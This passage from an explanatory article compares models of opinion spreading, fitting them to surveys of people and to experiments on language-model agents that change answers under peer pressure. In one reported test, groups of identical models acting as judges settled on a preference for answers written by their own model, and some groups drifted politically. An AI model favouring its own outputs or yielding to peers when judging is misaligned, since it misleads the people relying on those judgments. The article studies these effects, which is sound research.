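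These conclusions depend on the assumption that the field changes linearly with each characteristic. Suppose support for one side rises sharply at retirement age because of a pension policy. Retired people would then vote alike for a reason that a linear field cannot capture, and their agreement could appear in the fit as an effect of friendships among them. The method also cannot measure very strong couplings, because once the coupling is large enough for all linked people to agree, increasing it does not change the votes.

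### Following people through a campaign

Researchers can test updating rules on individuals by surveying the same people repeatedly. Galesic and Stein did this with two groups. The first was 80 people in a dormitory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around the 2008 presidential election. Their phones recorded who was within about ten metres of whom. The second was 94 people who completed four online surveys in early 2016 and reported what up to three of their contacts thought.

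Galesic and Stein compared three rules, under which people copy a random contact, follow the majority of their contacts, or follow one trusted person, such as a close friend or an expert. Under each rule, people also give some weight to their own leanings. The table shows the typical error in predicting individual answers on a scale from −1 to 1, so the largest possible error is 2. The first three rows come from the dormitory and the others from the online survey.

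| Question | Random contact | Majority | Trusted person | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of voting | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Preferred candidate | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| Sport per week | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Gun laws | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Fear of terrorism | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Vaccination | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 1.07 |

On every question here, assuming that people follow the majority predicted their answers better than assuming that they copy a random contact, though often only slightly. For vaccination, assuming that they follow one trusted person predicted best, perhaps because people listened to their doctors. The weight people gave to their contacts also varied. In the dormitory, it was 88% for whether to vote but only 38% for which candidate to prefer.

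The online survey was the stricter test because Galesic and Stein kept the average parameters from the dormitory instead of fitting new ones. But random answers are an easy baseline to beat. The fitted models imply that only 6% to 21% of people in the dormitory reconsidered between surveys, so predicting that nobody changes would be a harder baseline. The online participants also described their contacts' views themselves, so they may have imagined more agreement than there was.

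The majority rule is also not quite an Ising model, because a two-to-one majority has the same effect as a unanimous one. Galesic and Stein found that different rules produced similar trends for the whole group, even when the rules made different predictions about individuals. A model may therefore track a group's average opinion well but have the wrong rule for the group's members.

### How language models respond to their peers

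Researchers can control exactly what a language model sees, so they can measure its response to other votes without the complication that people choose their own friends. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had answered a question "yes" or "no" and that some share of its ten peers had answered the opposite, then asked for its final answer. They used 45 questions about green energy, vaccination and responsible AI, and repeated each situation 30 times.

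The chance of switching followed an S-curve. For questions about green energy, the table gives the share of opposing peers at which the model switched half the time.

| What the question asks about | From "yes" to "no" | From "no" to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |

Under majority dynamics, every entry would be 50%. A Glauber voter with a field could have unequal entries, but each row would add up to 100%, because the voter's previous vote doesn't affect its next one. Each of the five rows adds up to between 137% and 161%, so Gemini tended to stick to its previous answer. The difference between the two columns measures Gemini's lean, which was towards "yes" on values and towards "no" on attitudes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was much easier to sway and typically switched when only 40%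 to 50% of its peers disagreed.

Such leans can decide what a group does. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 100 Gemini agents on ten different networks, with 80% on one side of a question about the financial benefits of green energy. Every group with a "no" majority became unanimous, usually within four or five rounds, but some with a "yes" majority never did, including the one in which every agent saw all the others.

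The switching thresholds can explain this. On this question, an agent at "no" had an even chance of switching when about 95% of its peers disagreed, while an agent at "yes" needed only 55%. In a fully connected group with 20% at "no", each "no" agent sees about 81% at "yes", which is below its threshold. On a ring-like network where each agent has 19 neighbours, some "no" agents happen to see almost nobody else at "no". They switch first, which leaves other "no" agents more isolated, and groups on this network always reached agreement.

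### A grid of language models

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put copies of a language model on a square grid, told each one whether its four neighbours had chosen "yes" or "no", and asked which it would like. The largest grid had 1,225 agents, and De Nobili made about a billion requests to three small models. He estimated h and J by logistic regression at different sampling temperatures, which control how randomly a language model chooses its words.

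In all three models, the lean towards one answer was much stronger than the influence of neighbours. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B had a field of about 2.8 and a coupling of about 0.35. With these values, an agent whose four neighbours all disagree with its preferred answer still gives that answer 94% of the time. The agents would therefore have agreed even without influencing each other.

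De Nobili also measured how the largest fluctuations of the average vote grew with the width of the grid. In the Ising model they grow as the width to the power 1.75.

| Agents | Exponent | Fitted coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | About 0.35 at the lowest temperature |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 1.75 ± 0.13 | Near 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Ising model at its critical point | 1.75 | 0.441 |

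De Nobili describes the exponents as close to the Ising value but incompatible with it. Phi-4-mini's exponent matches, but De Nobili considers this a coincidence, because agents that hardly influence one another cannot develop the long-range correlations of a critical point. Its lean disappears over a narrow range of temperatures, which produces a similar peak in the fluctuations. A matching exponent is therefore weak evidence for an Ising model unless the coupling matches too.

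De Nobili also proposes the ratio h/J as a measure of how reliable a consensus is. On this view, agreement is informative only if influence is at least about as strong as the agents' own lean. But Condorcet's voters have no coupling, so their ratio is infinite, and their agreement is excellent evidence. A strong lean is helpful if it changes with the truth, but harmful if it favours "yes" whichever answer is true. We could separate the two by fitting h once on questions whose true answer is "yes" and again on questions whose true answer is "no". Half the difference between the two fitted values is the pull towards the truth. De Nobili's agents had no question to answer, so their leans contain no information about accuracy.

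### Debates and mathematics problems

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) fitted the mean-field equation to the change in a group's average answer from one round to the next. Eleven models chose between two meaningless symbols, or decided whether a man or a woman should do a given job. At low sampling temperatures, groups quickly turned a slight initial preference into near-unanimity, as the equation predicts for strong coupling. The estimated conformity varied greatly between models. It was highest for DeepSeek V3 and negative for OpenAI's models, which tended to move away from the others' answers.

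In one of Okawa's tests, groups of six identical models compared pairs of chatbot answers that people had already rated. At sampling temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled within one or two rounds on a preference for answers written by their own model, a shared error that the models' influence on one another helped to entrench. These groups agreed with the human ratings less often than groups at higher temperatures did.

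The largest of these studies also had questions with known answers. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents, each group using one of four language models. The groups discussed 40 mathematics problems with two possible answers and 20 political statements. On the mathematics problems, each agent had seen the solution to a different problem, which gave the agents different expertise. For eight rounds, the agents sent one another short messages with an answer and a reason. The researchers labelled some connections between agents as friendly and others as unfriendly.

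El and colleagues derived a Glauber-type voting rule from an energy function and fitted it to the agents' changes of mind. They scored predictions so that always predicting no change gets 50%. With a single coupling strength, the model scored barely above 50% in several cases. With separate weights for friendly and unfriendly connections, it predicted the next round with 75% to 86% accuracy, including on questions not used in the fitting. Predictions of all eight rounds from the starting votes were right 61% to 77% of the time. Including the details of the network did not always improve predictions. For Gemma 3n on new mathematics problems, a rule that used only the group's average vote predicted all eight rounds almost as well (68.3% compared with 68.4%).

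The same method predicted the next votes in a group of 64 agents with about 80% accuracy. Half of the agents used GPT-5.6-sol and half used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The fitted couplings were strong enough to put all the groups on the side of the critical point where agreement tends to last. One of the models in this study was Llama 3.1 8B, which on De Nobili's grid had a weak coupling compared with its lean. The agents on the grid saw only "yes" or "no", while those in the discussions read one another's reasons. A language model's coupling is therefore not fixed, and may change with the task and the wording of the messages.

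On the mathematics problems, discussion tended to improve majority accuracy. For all four models, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong. On the political statements, which had no known correct answer, groups using three of the four models drifted to the political right.

El and colleagues attribute the improvement in mathematics to the greater influence of agents who have the right answer. For GPT-4o-mini, a friendly neighbour with the right answer adds 3.22 to an agent's log-odds of being right, while one with the wrong answer subtracts 2.91. This is equivalent to an ordinary coupling with a weight of 3.07, the average of the two, plus a constant pull of about 0.16 towards the truth for each friendly neighbour. Doucette and colleagues assumed this kind of influence in their "righteous argument", where the truth spreads more easily than error.

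Agents might also improve because they get several chances to solve the problem. The fitted field is calculated from descriptions of the agent and the question, so it may not capture a tendency to find the right answer on a second attempt. Researchers could then mistake that tendency for the influence of neighbours, since both can move agents towards the right answer. To separate the two effects, they could let some agents work on the same problems for eight rounds without messages, and send others their neighbours' answers without the reasons.
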